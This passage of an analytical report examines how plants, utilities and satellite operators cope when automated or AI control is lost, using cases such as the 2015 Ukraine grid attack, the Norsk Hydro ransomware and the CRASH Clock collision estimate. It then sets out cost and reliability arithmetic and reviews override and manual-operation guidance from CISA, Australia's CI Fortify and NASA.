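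The main difference, though, was that the trial had a person take over steering from Kurs without replacing the measurements Kurs also provided. The same could happen when a plant removes an AI controller. If the model also estimates something that no sensor measures directly, such as product purity between laboratory tests, operators who resume control of the valves will lack a reading they had come to rely on.

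### Power restored by hand in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. They had entered the companies' office networks months earlier through infected email attachments and collected the passwords staff used to reach SCADA, the system that controls substations remotely. That afternoon they logged in as operators and opened one circuit breaker after another. At one company, staff watched the attackers move the cursor across their screen and could not regain control. US prosecutors later charged officers of Russian military intelligence over the attack.

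The attackers also tried to slow the repair. They wiped computers, flooded a call centre with calls and interfered with the control centres' backup power. They overwrote the software in the devices that passed commands to the substations, so operators could not have closed the breakers remotely even from a clean computer. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and power returned within one to six hours.

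At the company that served the Kyiv region, 30 substations were disconnected for about three hours. If a crew needed an hour to reach and reconnect each one, ten crews could do the work in that time. The task was manageable because a breaker has two positions and stays where it is set, so the crews did not have to keep adjusting it as operators of a distillation tower would.

The three companies restored power within hours, but getting the automation back took far longer. Two months after the attack, US investigators reported that all three were still working under constraints. Customers no longer noticed the loss, but without full remote control, the companies still needed people who could reach the substations whenever something had to change.

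Most of the grid's own equipment can stand idle during a power cut without damage, but customers are at greater risk. Homes cool within hours in December, and hospitals depend on generators and fuel. The crews had several hours before the worst of this harm, which was enough time to drive to substations.

### Norsk Hydro without its computers

On the night of 18 March 2019, ransomware began encrypting files on computers and servers at Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees. Staff cut the links between sites to stop it spreading, and put up notices telling colleagues not to connect anything to the network. The company refused to pay the attackers and rebuilt its systems from backups while its plants carried on with more manual work.

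Some plants managed better than others, depending on what they made. The smelters kept production close to normal. The division that presses aluminium into window frames, car parts and other shapes produced only about half its usual output in the first days. A week later, most of that division had recovered to 70 or 80 percent of its usual output, but its building-products unit was still almost at a standstill.

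A smelter produces much the same metal around the clock, so its staff know what to do the next day even without a computer. But an extrusion plant fills many different orders, each with its own alloy, shape, length and customer. Its presses could still run after the attack, but staff had lost the data on what to make and where to send it. They worked from printed lists, and news reports describe retired employees returning to help because they remembered how the plants had run on paper.

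Norsk Hydro mainly lost the planning layer of its control systems and kept most of the regulation layer, but output fell and operations required more labour. The company estimated the cost at 550 to 650 million kroner (roughly 65 to 75 million dollars) for the first half of 2019. The attack also delayed its first-quarter accounts until June.

The smelters could not have stopped safely for long. If their aluminium-making cells lose power for more than a few hours, the metal inside begins to solidify, and restarting a line can take months. A press, by contrast, can stand idle overnight. The company was therefore fortunate that the attack was most damaging in the operations that could most easily stop. Norsk Hydro's weeks of manual work don't answer the SANS survey's question about running without central control, because its plants still had much of that control.

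### Water utilities in Minnesota

On 28 July 2026, Minnesota state officials announced that a cyberattack had targeted more than 30 water systems. They did not ask residents to change what they drank, according to ABC News' *Minnesota water systems hit with cyberattack, state officials say* (2026). KDHL's *Statewide Response Activated Following Cyber Attack Targeting Minnesota Water Systems* reports that the attack took place the previous weekend and that the affected cities included Plymouth and South St. Paul.

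Other states soon found attacks too. Michigan reported nine affected systems on 1 August, and an official there said all of them were operating safely (Associated Press' *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026)). By 3 August the count had reached seven states and the FBI had issued an alert, according to Shea (2026), in *Minnesota water systems hit in cyberattacks said to reach seven states*. At the end of July, investigators were still looking for the source. Officials were warning about Iranian hackers at the time (Associated Press' *Cyberattacks on Minnesota water systems investigated as officials warn about Iranian hackers* (2026)), but those warnings do not establish that Iranian hackers carried out this attack.

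The fact that the water stayed safe is weak evidence that utilities can do without their control systems. The operators may have run the pumps by hand, but they may instead have relied on controllers at each site, or the attackers may never have interrupted the automation.

One advantage of water systems is storage. Suppose a town's tower holds 2 million litres and the town uses 100,000 litres an hour. If every pump stops, the tower takes 20 hours to empty. Pressure at the taps drops before that, but an operator would still have most of a working day to drive to the pumping station and start a pump from the panel on the wall. Chemical dosing allows less time, because water with the wrong dose may already be on its way to customers when somebody notices.

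An attack on 30 systems at once could also overwhelm the people who would normally help. A contractor who can visit three towns a day would need ten days to reach all 30. Utilities that escaped the first wave had some warning. Marshall's municipal utility kept monitoring its unaffected system, and its water operations manager described a call with state and federal agencies about the attacks (Marshall Independent's *Water systems on alert* (2026)).

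### The CRASH Clock

No operator has yet lost control of an entire large satellite constellation for days. *An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele, Heiland et al., 2025) estimated what would happen if every satellite in low Earth orbit stopped manoeuvring at once. Its measure, the Collision Realization and Significant Harm (CRASH) Clock, is the expected time until two tracked objects come close enough that they could collide.

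The calculation treats objects in orbit rather like molecules in a gas. It divides the space around Earth into thin spherical shells and counts the satellites, rocket bodies and pieces of debris in each. For every shell,

collisions per second = relative speed × volume of the shell × sum over pairs of object types (density of one type × density of the other × collision area)

Adding up the shells gives the rate for all of low Earth orbit, and the Clock is 1 divided by that rate.

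Thiele and colleagues take Starlink's densest shell to be 30 kilometres thick, at an altitude of about 550 kilometres, with roughly one satellite in every 5 million cubic kilometres, or about 3,600 in total. Two of them would typically meet at a relative speed of 10 kilometres a second. If the collision area is 300 square metres, each satellite sweeps through 259 cubic kilometres a day, and the chance that another satellite is in the way is about 1 in 19,000. Multiplying by 3,600, and halving because every collision involves two satellites, gives 0.094 collisions a day, or one in about 11 days.

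The paper's first version left out the halving step, so it got 5.3 days from the same numbers. It put the Clock for all of low Earth orbit at 2.8 days for June 2025. After comments from other specialists, the team revised this to 5.5 days and changed the January 2018 figure from 121 days to 164 (The Brighter Side of News' *Researchers believe a satellite crash could happen in 5.5 days*). Some news reports still give the old numbers.

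The revised Clock has fallen quickly as companies have launched more satellites. The Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock* page gives 62 days for January 2021, 11 for January 2023 and 3 for 20 March 2026. Thiele and colleagues' latest value is 2.5 days, for 4 May 2026.

The first collision could come much sooner or later than the 2.5-day average. If collisions occur independently at a steady rate, the formula used for urgent incidents on a Mars mission gives an 18 percent chance of at least one collision in a twelve-hour outage, 33 percent in one day and 94 percent in a week. Thiele and colleagues suggest calling the situation dangerous once the chance of a collision within a day passes 50 percent, which would happen at a Clock of 1.4 days.

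The result depends heavily on how close two objects must come to count. The standard version assumes sizes of 10 metres, 5 metres and 10 centimetres for different kinds of object, and so counts encounters that could end in a collision. Using 4.8 metres, 2.4 metres and 10 centimetres instead raises the Clock for June 2025 from 5.5 days to 23 and lowers the chance of a collision during a week-long outage from 72 percent to 26. Thiele and colleagues accept that either choice is defensible, but warn that the smaller sizes may underestimate the danger.

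The formula also places the objects in each shell at random, whereas companies arrange their satellites to avoid one another. Even so, when the team simulated the actual orbits of June 2025 for a month, the frequency of close approaches was within a factor of two of the formula's prediction. However, the team ran only one simulation per date for the closest approaches, and a well-arranged constellation might stay orderly during an outage of a few hours.

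Aaron Rosengren, an engineer who did not work on the study, said in Scientific American's *Satellites Used to Have Months to Avoid Collisions* that "the exact number matters less than the trend." That seems right, since the smaller assumed sizes also give a steep fall, from 701 days in 2018 to 23 in 2025.

The Clock has two other limits. It understates the risk by leaving out objects too small to track, more than a million of which are potentially lethal according to Lawler (2026), *A new CRASH Clock measures the chance of satellite collisions*. It can also overstate the risk because it assumes that all operators lose control at once. Lawler, one of the Clock's authors, calls this a worst case that a very strong solar storm, a bad software update or a cyberattack could cause. An update would normally affect only one company's satellites, but this would hardly help if they were Starlink's,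 since the June 2025 figure for collisions involving Starlink satellites was already about 6 days.

*'Crash Clock' reveals how soon satellite collisions would occur* recounts that after a solar storm in 2003, operators did not know where their satellites were for days. Nothing collided, but only a few hundred working satellites were in orbit then. During the storm of May 2024, nearly half of the active satellites in low Earth orbit manoeuvred. These manoeuvres and the changing drag made it very difficult to predict close approaches.

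In a smaller lapse in 2019, a bug in SpaceX's alert system hid a rising collision risk from its staff. The European Space Agency, a second operator with separate software, served as the fallback and had to move its own satellite instead.

The Clock covers only the time until the first collision, not the time until Kessler syndrome, the runaway growth of debris, which would take decades or longer. *Effects of a Nuclear Detonation in Low Earth Orbit* (Petersen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) explores what might happen in between by simulating a one-megaton explosion whose radiation disables about 98 percent of satellites within a week. The expected number of collisions is about 3 in the first 15 days, 19 in the first year (compared with one if nothing explodes) and 20 within two years. The collision rate falls because air resistance removes many of the dead satellites from the lower orbits.

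Petersen and colleagues also used the satellites' actual dimensions to calculate the time to a collision without manoeuvring for January 2026, and got about 4 days. The Clock's value for that month was 3.8 days. This agreement supports the estimate, although Thiele worked on both studies. After a software outage, unlike a nuclear explosion, operators could regain control and start dodging again.

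The Clock's figure of 2.5 days applies to satellites that cannot move, so it does not estimate how long orbit would stay safe without AI. Being unable to move is much worse than losing the software that decides when to move. If SpaceX withdrew only its avoidance software, the satellites would still hold their orbits and respond to commands from analysts on Earth.

### A hosted AI model withdrawn for 19 days

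On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced AI models, which returned on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). The case shows one way a model can suddenly become unavailable, but it is not evidence that any plant had to stop or that any spacecraft was in danger.

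This kind of loss is possible because the models run on computers that the supplier controls, and customers reach them over a network. A customer can have working equipment, trained staff and a paid-up contract and still lose the model. Yokogawa's newest control system, by contrast, runs its AI inside the plant's own controller. A government could still forbid its use, or the supplier could stop maintaining it, but the controller would not stop just because a remote server did.

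Nineteen days is also long compared with an ordinary override. If a hosted model had been setting the valves on a tower like the one at ENEOS, which needs an adjustment every 15 minutes, operators would have had to make about 1,800 rounds of adjustments before the model came back. The work would have fallen to every shift, including any staff who had joined since the AI took over.

A plant could switch to another supplier's model instead, but it would need to have tested that model first. Language models performed very differently from one another in Alhazmi's simulated chemical plant, so an untested replacement might do more damage than having no model.

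### What separated the cases

The table compares the cases by the conditions that decided how well people coped. The entries for satellites describe the Clock's hypothetical outage.

| Case | Warning time | Working local controls | Practised staff | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mir, 1997 | A planned trial, but well under a minute to correct the final error | Yes, without readings of distance or speed | Last ground training over four months old | None in the last seconds; sealing off Spektr saved the station |
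| Ukraine, 2015 | None that operators could use | Yes, at each substation | Yes, crews knew the breakers | For the equipment, but not for customers |
| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | None that staff could use | Mostly, but without order data | Partly; retired staff helped | For the presses, but not for the smelters |
| Minnesota, 2026 | Some days for utilities hit later or not at all | Not established | Not established | Stored water gives some hours |
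| Satellites without manoeuvring | Up to a few days before a solar storm, none before a faulty update | None | Of little use if satellites do not respond | None |
| Hosted AI model, 2026 | Not established | Depends on the customer | Depends on the customer | Depends on the customer |

Warning time only partly explains these outcomes, because notice helps only if people use it to prepare the fallback. Mission control chose the date of the Mir trial, but it still ended in a collision. The Ukrainian companies and Norsk Hydro coped without useful warning. Attackers had been inside both sets of networks for months, but nobody had detected them.

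Local controls mattered more than staff skill. In Ukraine and at Norsk Hydro, these controls still worked, so people could walk up to the equipment and operate it. They lost convenience, speed and information about the wider system, all of which cost money. Nobody can do the same on a satellite, so an operator who loses the link or the thrusters has no manual backup, however skilled the staff.

Six cases are too few to rank the conditions with confidence, and they are not a random sample. People write about collisions and blackouts but seldom about controller failures that plant staff handled without an accident, so the record may make manual operation look more dramatic than it usually is. It may also leave out plants that could not run safely without automated control but have never lost it.

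A plant that lost an AI model today would probably be like Norsk Hydro, with lower output and more work but equipment that still responds. However, if the only useful readings came through the AI, its staff could have as little information as Tsibliev had.

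## Costs and failure rates with and without AI control

When a plant loses its AI and keeps running at lower output, its owner bears the cost of extra labour and lost production. Preparing for that loss costs money every year, including years when nothing goes wrong. Owners can compare these costs with a short calculation, but it requires failure rates, which are much harder to find than the costs.

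### The yearly comparison

For any way of running the equipment,

yearly cost = running cost + failures per year × average loss per failure

Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, describes risk in much the same way, as the frequency of a hazardous event multiplied by its consequences. With AI control, the owner also has to pay to keep the fallback ready. This means drills, staff on call, spare equipment, and engineers' time to keep the older control loops tuned. "Failures" here covers every way of losing the AI, including a supplier's decision to withdraw it. AI control is the cheaper choice if

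saving in running cost > cost of readiness + extra losses from failures

The figures in this table are illustrative and are based on two assumptions: a failure costs $10 million if the operator recovers from it and $60 million otherwise, and a ready fallback raises the chance of recovery from 30 to 80 percent.

| Millions of dollars, except failures | AI, fallback not ready | AI, fallback ready | No AI |
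|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost per year | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| Readiness per year | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Failures per year | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Average loss per failure | 45 | 20 | 20 |
| **Total per year** | **14.5** | **13.5** | **15** |

In this example AI control is worth having even though it fails twice as often, because it saves $4 million a year in running costs. However, a single $60 million loss could bankrupt a small company, even if such losses are rare enough to be affordable on average. Such a company might sensibly pay more for readiness than the averages justify, as people do when they buy insurance.

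### When a ready fallback pays

Readiness pays for itself if its yearly cost is less than

failures per year × improvement in the chance of recovery × saving per recovery

If there is one failure every ten years, the chance of recovery improves by 50 percentage points, and each recovery saves $50 million, the expected saving is 0.1 × 0.5 × $50 million, or $2.5 million a year. These figures are also illustrative, but Norsk Hydro's loss of roughly $65 million to $75 million suggests that $50 million is not too high for a large company.

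If the AI failed only once in a hundred years, readiness would be worth $250,000 a year. The more reliable an AI appears, the less reason its owner has to spend money on a fallback, so the argument depends on how accurate the reliability estimate is. The improvement in recovery also needs checking. If a fault does its harm before anyone can respond, a trained person does not improve the chance of recovery, and the money would be better spent on an automatic trip. However, drills and local gauges also help when the conventional automation fails, and a calculation that counts only AI failures omits that benefit.

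### What a clean record proves

Owners often estimate reliability from a period without failures. Suppose failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). This chance is 5 percent when λT = 3.0, so

95 percent upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/T

If the true rate were higher than the bound, the chance of a record with no failures would be less than one in twenty.

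By the plant's account, the AI at the ENEOS tower has run for more than four years without causing problems. Four years is about 35,000 hours, which gives an upper bound of roughly 9 failures per 100,000 hours, or 0.75 a year. For equipment that works continuously, the lowest of the four safety integrity levels in IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. The bound is nearly nine times that limit. According to *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015), an assessor needs 300,000 failure-free hours (34 years of continuous running) to be 95 percent confident that a system meets the limit, and 460,000 hours (52 years) to be 99 percent confident.

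The ENEOS controller does not have to meet this level, because the tower has separate safeguards. But the same arithmetic limits what the cost comparison can show. In the table, AI control with a ready fallback is cheaper than no AI only if the AI fails less than once every 5.7 years. Showing this with 95 percent confidence from the operating record alone would take 17 years without a failure. At the upper bound of 0.75 failures a year, AI control would cost $26.5 million a year, compared with $15 million without it. The real rate may well be far lower, but the owner would need other evidence of that, such as the quality of the testing.

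Even the 3/T bound holds only under conditions that real plants rarely meet. Ladkin and Littlewood list three:

- **The software will face the same mix of inputs in future as in the past.** They insist on "identical", not merely similar. Some programs have a maintenance mode that starts when a particular combination of inputs arrives. Years of ordinary records would contain no example of it, and the program would then fail at a new site that occasionally sent that combination.
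- **Somebody has detected every failure.** A controller that chose a bad setting just before an operator happened to change it may have left no trace in the log.
- **Failures follow a Poisson process.** Their rate is constant, and each run starts afresh, with nothing left over from the last one.

Developers can be wrong about what their software depends on. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not use GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended. Ladkin and Littlewood also discuss a client with logs of about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system. That is far more than the formula requires, but they see no practical way to show that a new application would give the operating system the same inputs.

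The ENEOS tower's record has similar weaknesses. Strictly, the count of operating hours restarts at zero with each new version of the model, and the plant has apparently changed versions at least once. Hours from other plants would help only if those plants ran the same software under the same mix of conditions.

Consecutive hours also resemble one another, so a thousand uneventful hours may provide little more evidence than ten. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) derives cautious bounds for tests that may be related in this way, and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) lets an assessor check how much doubt about independence weakens a result. The second paper cites a target of no more than one failure in 10,000 demands, which assessors used for the protection system of Britain's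 Sizewell B nuclear power station. Under the usual assumption that tests are independent, 99 percent confidence that a system meets this target requires 46,000 demands without a failure.

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out that an estimated failure rate of 0.003 does not by itself show that a program has exceeded a limit of 0.001. If the estimate comes from 3 failures in 1,000 runs, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 0.0008, which is within the limit, but if it comes from 30 in 10,000, a rate below about 0.002 is implausible. The paper's tool, DISE, calculates the range of plausible failure rates, which engineers can also use to check whether a repair has reduced the rate far enough.

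### Why separate safeguards relax the requirement

An AI controller has to be extremely reliable only if nothing else stands between its mistakes and an accident. With a separate safeguard,

accidents per year = dangerous failures of the controller per year × chance that the safeguard fails when needed

If the ENEOS controller failed dangerously 0.75 times a year, the highest rate plausible given its record, a shutdown system that fails once in 100 demands would limit accidents to 0.0075 a year, or one every 133 years. Showing that the shutdown system works is usually much easier than showing that the AI never fails dangerously.

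IEC 61511, the standard for process plants, applies this caution to conventional controllers too. The *Functional Safety Podcast*, from the safety consultancy Kenexis, discusses a clause that forbids designers to assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about once in 11 years. To claim a lower rate, designers have to treat the controller as safety equipment. They can also credit a control system used as a protective layer with reducing risk by a factor of ten at most, the same limit that HSE sets for an alarm and an operator.

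Both calculations assume that the controller and the safeguard fail independently. According to Kenexis, the engineer Ed Marszal warns in the podcast that a hot standby, a second controller waiting to take over from the first, does not count as redundancy for this purpose. A fault in their shared software would stop both controllers.

### Why human and machine error rates are hard to compare

Comparing failure rates with and without AI control requires a rate for operation without AI, but published figures on human error seldom include one. *Analyzing human errors in flight mission operations* examined 1,580 reports of anomalies on NASA's Voyager and Magellan probes between 1977 and 1991, and classed 38 percent of the errors as human. This percentage is a share of all errors, so it doesn't show how often people made them. If the hardware and software had gone wrong half as often, the human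 share would have risen to 55 percent with the same number of human errors.

Calculating a failure rate requires a count of opportunities for failure, such as the number of commands sent. JPL tracks errors in command files, which Meshkat's *The Art & Science of Managing Command File Errors* describes as pieces of software that people send to a spacecraft to control it. NASA's *Europa Clipper Uses New Software Assurance Process* (2015) reports that JPL could predict the pattern of these errors from a base rate and a few other factors. Comparing an AI's error rate with that of human writers would be fair if the AI wrote the same kinds of files under the same pressure and the same people checked them.

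In practice, people and machines seldom work under equal conditions. For example, an AI and human operators might both make one error per 1,000 hours in calm conditions and ten per 1,000 in difficult ones. If the AI ran the plant for 9,000 calm hours and handed control to people for 1,000 difficult hours, the AI would make 9 errors and the people 10. The people's hourly error rate would be ten times the AI's, even though both perform equally well under the same conditions. Some of RoviSys's controllers similarly hand control back to people when they meet an unfamiliar product.

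Accident records also leave out errors that were caught in time. If an AI makes ten dangerous errors a year and operators catch nine, the record shows one accident. A manager who removed the operators because of that record would get ten. The two successful Mars drives can't show whether the rover would have failed if the drivers hadn't adjusted Claude's route near the sand ripples. Interlocks catch human errors too, so the record can also make human control look safer than it is.

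Serious failures are too rare to support many firm conclusions, even when conditions are fair and records are complete. Both of Claude's drives succeeded, but two successes out of two are compatible with a failure rate as high as 78 percent. If one controller fails once in ten years and another once in twenty, an analyst would need about 470 years of operation with each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. Large fleets can accumulate that much experience, but single plants and planetary probes cannot.

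### The measured data on costs and accidents

Stahl reports that NASA's science directorate spent $2.4 billion on mission operations in the 2010s. A 15 percent saving would have been $360 million across all its missions. NASA spent roughly $2.4 billion to build and launch the Perseverance rover. If AI raised the chance of losing one such rover by 15 percentage points over the decade, the expected loss would cancel the saving.

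Staffing figures are easier to find but harder to convert into cost savings, because no one has shown how many flight controllers an AI could replace on any mission. The steam saving at ENEOS also cannot be included in the comparison without the number of tonnes saved, the price of steam and the cost of maintaining the model.

Nobody appears to have published accident rates for AI and human control of the same equipment. For AI and conventional automation, the closest comparison is Alhazmi's simulated chemical plant, where neither the best language model nor the full set of conventional loops tripped the plant in 39 runs. If all 39 runs were independent, the trip rate for either could still be as high as 7 percent. But the runs were 13 scenarios repeated three times, and if the repeats added no new information, the rate could be as high as 21 percent. The data therefore cannot show which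 is safer, though the conventional loops did better on output.

### The case for AI-run constellations

Halliwell (2026), a partner at a space investment firm, argues in *AI is ready to run spacecraft* that constellations are outgrowing their human operators because no ground team can watch thousands of satellites and deal with dozens of close-approach warnings a day. Space.com published the op-ed on 3 August and significantly revised it four days later. The revised text adds that AI does not replace human oversight. ESA likewise says that traditional operations "will not be viable" with more than 40,000 satellites forecast to launch within ten years.

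The premise is sound for watching thousands of satellites, but less so for handling the warnings. At an hour each, 48 warnings a day would occupy six analysts. Starlink's 1,100 or so manoeuvres a day would need far more staff, but conventional software apparently handles them. AI therefore has to beat the running cost of conventional automation. Most of the saving from replacing people with software is available without AI, so Halliwell's case depends on AI doing something more, such as recognising faults that no fixed limit would catch.

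Size is one reason to use AI control in a constellation. The loss of one satellite out of thousands matters little, and 1,000 satellites accumulate 35,000 hours of operating experience in about a day and a half. But the satellites all run much the same software, so a bad update could disable many at once. Those 35,000 hours also cover only a day and a half of space weather and traffic, so they provide almost no evidence of how the AI would perform in a solar storm.

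Some in the industry think the evidence is already good enough. SatNews (2026) reports that at a symposium in February 2026, a speaker named Lee denied that trust limits autonomy and cited the long history of autonomous cruise missiles as proof that engineers know how to validate such systems. The analogy is weak because a missile flies once, for a few hours at most, on a route that people have planned, whereas a satellite has to cope with unplanned conditions for years. The history of missiles is also little evidence that engineers can validate learned models, since they validated autonomous missiles long before such models could fly anything.

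### The case for human decisions

Tremper (2026), in *AI is not ready to fly solo in space*, takes the opposite view, that AI is not yet intelligent enough to handle the unknowns of spaceflight and keep travellers safe. A later Science News newsletter, *Space tech* (2026), explains why. AI models analyse large amounts of data well but handle unprecedented events badly. Such events are common in space, and one miscalculation can destroy a spacecraft or kill its crew. AI should therefore do the heavy computation while human experts make the final decisions.

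The value of a human decision depends on what is at stake and how often someone has to make one. A $10,000 expert review of a route for a $2.4 billion rover would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of losing the rover by at least one in 240,000. Having an analyst approve each Starlink manoeuvre at $100 apiece would cost about $42 million a year, nearly all of it spent on manoeuvres that needed no correction. These review prices are illustrative, but the two cases differ so much that more accurate prices would hardly change the conclusion.

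Science News is therefore right about decisions that are rare, costly and slow. Its rule cannot apply to a Mars landing, where the final decision has to be made on board. It also does not fit the newsletter's own example of routine practice, a rover that drives itself around obstacles, because nobody approves each turn Perseverance makes. The argument assumes that people handle unprecedented events better than AI does. They may, since a person can reason from general knowledge, but the operators at Three Mile Island at first did worse than the automation.

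Halliwell and Science News disagree less than their headlines suggest. After the revision, both want people to oversee the AI. One writes mainly about fleets of replaceable satellites and the other about missions where a single mistake could be fatal. Both could be right, since the losses per failure are so different.

### AI only where conventional control falls short

Many engineers start by applying AI to a task that existing controls do badly. ENEOS chose two valves that its staff had failed to automate by other means. Stanford University's *AI advances robot navigation on the International Space Station* (2025) describes the same motive for trying machine learning on the Astrobee robot, since many station tasks had been too complex and computationally demanding for robots to do on their own.

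*AI actually flying on spacecraft today is a narrow fix* (Brown, 2026) presents most AI in space as a response to one physical problem, the limited amount of data a spacecraft can send home. Its examples include a Mars rover that picks its own laser targets with 93 percent accuracy and a satellite's first AI experiment, which a single engineer built in under two weeks.

Using AI only for narrow tasks compares well because each failure does little harm. Seven wrong laser targets in a hundred waste a few measurements, whereas the same error rate would be intolerable in a system that protects a reactor. Conventional control also stays in place for everything else, so staying ready to work without the AI requires little extra. The weakness is that narrow uses accumulate. An owner who justifies each one separately, with the same crew as the fallback, should repeat the calculation for losing all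 of them at once.

*AI for Autonomous Operation of Small Satellite Missions* (2026) describes a design from two British-based space companies, Craft Prospect and GMV, that would give AI a larger role. A planner trained by reinforcement learning proposes activities, and a supervisor program, simple enough to verify, checks the plans on board. The supervisor's cost is mostly one-time engineering work. If that cost were $5 million, an illustrative figure, it would add $5 million to the price of a single satellite but only $50,000 to the price of each of a hundred identical ones. An operator of many small satellites can therefore afford much better protection than the builder of one.

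### Keeping AI out of safety functions

The most restrictive position applies to equipment that acts as the last protection, where, according to Lundteigen, the current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, does not permit AI at all. Lundteigen also reports that four of the properties the standard calls for are hard to achieve with a trained model. Training data define what the model should do only implicitly, so there is no complete specification to check it against. Engineers cannot review the model for design faults as they review ordinary code. Its workings are neither simple nor easy to understand, and its behaviour can be unpredictable, especially if the training data were incomplete or performance declines over time.

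Engineers once raised similar objections to software. In the 1980s, when safety systems still used electrical relays, many doubted whether anyone could verify programmable controllers or find their hidden faults. The industry then developed methods for using the controllers safely, and programmable safety systems are now common. The same could happen with AI, although engineers could read the controllers' programs line by line, and nobody can yet do that with a large neural network.

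The cost comparison favours the restrictive position for now. A shutdown system sits idle nearly all the time, so a more sophisticated one saves little steam or labour, while its failure may kill people. Evidence of its reliability also takes a long time to collect. By Ladkin and Littlewood's figures, it takes 300 demands without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that a safety function fails less than once in 100 demands. At one real demand a year, that would take 300 years. A simulator could produce 300 demands in a day, but this helps only if they match the demands that will occur at the plant.

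A plant can use AI while keeping it out of safety functions. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) treats AI inside a safety function separately from conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. With a conventional safeguard, an owner can run an AI whose failure rate nobody can establish, but would lose that advantage by putting a learned model in the safeguard too.

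A strict ban could reduce safety in one arrangement. Lundteigen notes that a trained system may cover more situations than its designers first foresaw. Suppose a model could recognise early signs of a leak that no fixed limit detects, and could trigger an extra shutdown but never block or delay the conventional one. If it missed a leak, the plant would be no less protected than before, as long as staff had not relaxed other precautions because of the model. Its false alarms would interrupt production and put stress on the equipment. If each unnecessary shutdown cost $200,000 and the model prevented one $50 million accident every 50 years, it would pay for itself with up to five false shutdowns a year.

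## Rules on override and manual operation

When owners decide how much to spend on a fallback, they count mainly their own losses, but a failure can also cut off a town's water or kill an astronaut. Some owners will therefore spend too little unless a rule makes them spend more. A rule can require a fallback and a test that proves it works, or only a stop button and a named person. The second kind of rule costs much less to follow, but it protects people only if that person can act in time and the equipment is safe once it stops.

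### Voluntary advice on AI in plants

On 3 December 2025, CISA and its partners published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance is for owners and operators of critical infrastructure.

CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may overlook a danger because the AI did not flag it. They advise owners to train people to check the AI against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature and voltage readings or their own senses. Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation. The agencies suggest no numerical thresholds for switching away from the AI. At a tower like the one at ENEOS, where the AI normally keeps the level within 5 percent of its target, an owner might,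 for example, return control to the operators if the level stayed more than 10 percent off target for ten minutes.

Some of the agencies' most useful advice concerns contracts. Some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. The agencies advise owners to have the supplier specify when AI features can be switched off, to keep the operator in control of the switch, and to ask whether the product can run on site without constant access to the supplier's cloud. They also point out that a foreign supplier may have to obey its own government against a customer's interests. Six months later, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

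The agencies are blunter about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants. This leaves unclear whether language models should make ordinary operating decisions. In Alhazmi's simulated plant, a language model changed only production setpoints, none of them part of a safety function, but its changes still tripped the plant.

The guidance recommends a fallback but is vague about testing it. The agencies describe in some detail how to test the AI, first on purpose-built equipment and then on realistic systems outside production. They describe no equivalent test for the fallback, so an owner could follow all the testing advice without ever running the plant with the AI switched off.

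### CI Fortify and AI hosted elsewhere

The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify*, a programme about cyberattacks, gives firmer advice on fallbacks. It began in May 2026, and detailed advice on isolation followed in July. *CI Fortify* explains how operators of critical infrastructure should prepare to cut their vital systems off from all other networks and keep them running. The word "must" appears throughout, but it marks best practice and creates no legal duty.

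Operators first identify the smallest set of systems that can deliver the service, and the customers who depend on it most, such as military sites and lifeline services. They then set a delivery target based on what those customers need. Suppose a water utility normally supplies 30 million litres a day with AI scheduling its pumps, its critical customers need 12 million, and a crew working without the AI can supply 18 million. The utility would still meet its target without the AI, so the fallback is good enough even though it supplies much less than normal.

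Next, operators map every connection to the vital systems, including suppliers' remote access and cloud services, and build points where they can physically break those connections. The directorate expects that isolating the systems will trigger manual processes, and operators have to work out how they would carry on "for an extended period". It doesn't specify how long, but planning for weeks or months makes sense, since it also expects operators to compete for contractors, fuel and chemicals in a crisis.

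Isolating a control system from outside networks also cuts off its access to any AI that runs on a supplier's servers. The directorate gives the example of a fictional electricity company with a five-step plan, whose third step cuts all connections between the control systems and other networks. The company would lose a hosted model by that step at the latest, even though the model was working properly. Staff would then need the fallback while they were already dealing with a possible attack.

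AI inside the plant's own controller, as in Yokogawa's newest system, could keep running after the cut, but only if everything it depends on is also inside the plant. The directorate lists shared services that operators tend to forget, including login systems, storage and time signals. An AI server in the control room could stop because it checks passwords with a computer at head office. Even if it kept running, it would get no updates or help from its supplier during the isolation.

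The Australian Signals Directorate recommends periodically testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because isolating one at a time may not reveal every dependency. A plant with hosted AI that runs this test also learns whether it can operate without the AI, so the advice on networks is more demanding in practice than the advice on AI. The test is still milder than the loss of central control that the SANS survey asked about, because an isolated plant keeps its DCS. The directorate does not specify how often or how long to test. An hour's isolation would reveal that a login server is unreachable, but not that the crew is too small to cover three weeks of night shifts. The directorate also accepts that complete isolation may be impractical for operators with scattered sites or services that need the internet.

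### NASA's requirements for crewed spacecraft

NASA's human-rating standard is binding for crewed spacecraft that NASA develops or operates, and for commercial ones that fly NASA's missions. The current version (NASA, 2023) requires that the crew be able to "manually override higher level software control and automation", unless switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe.

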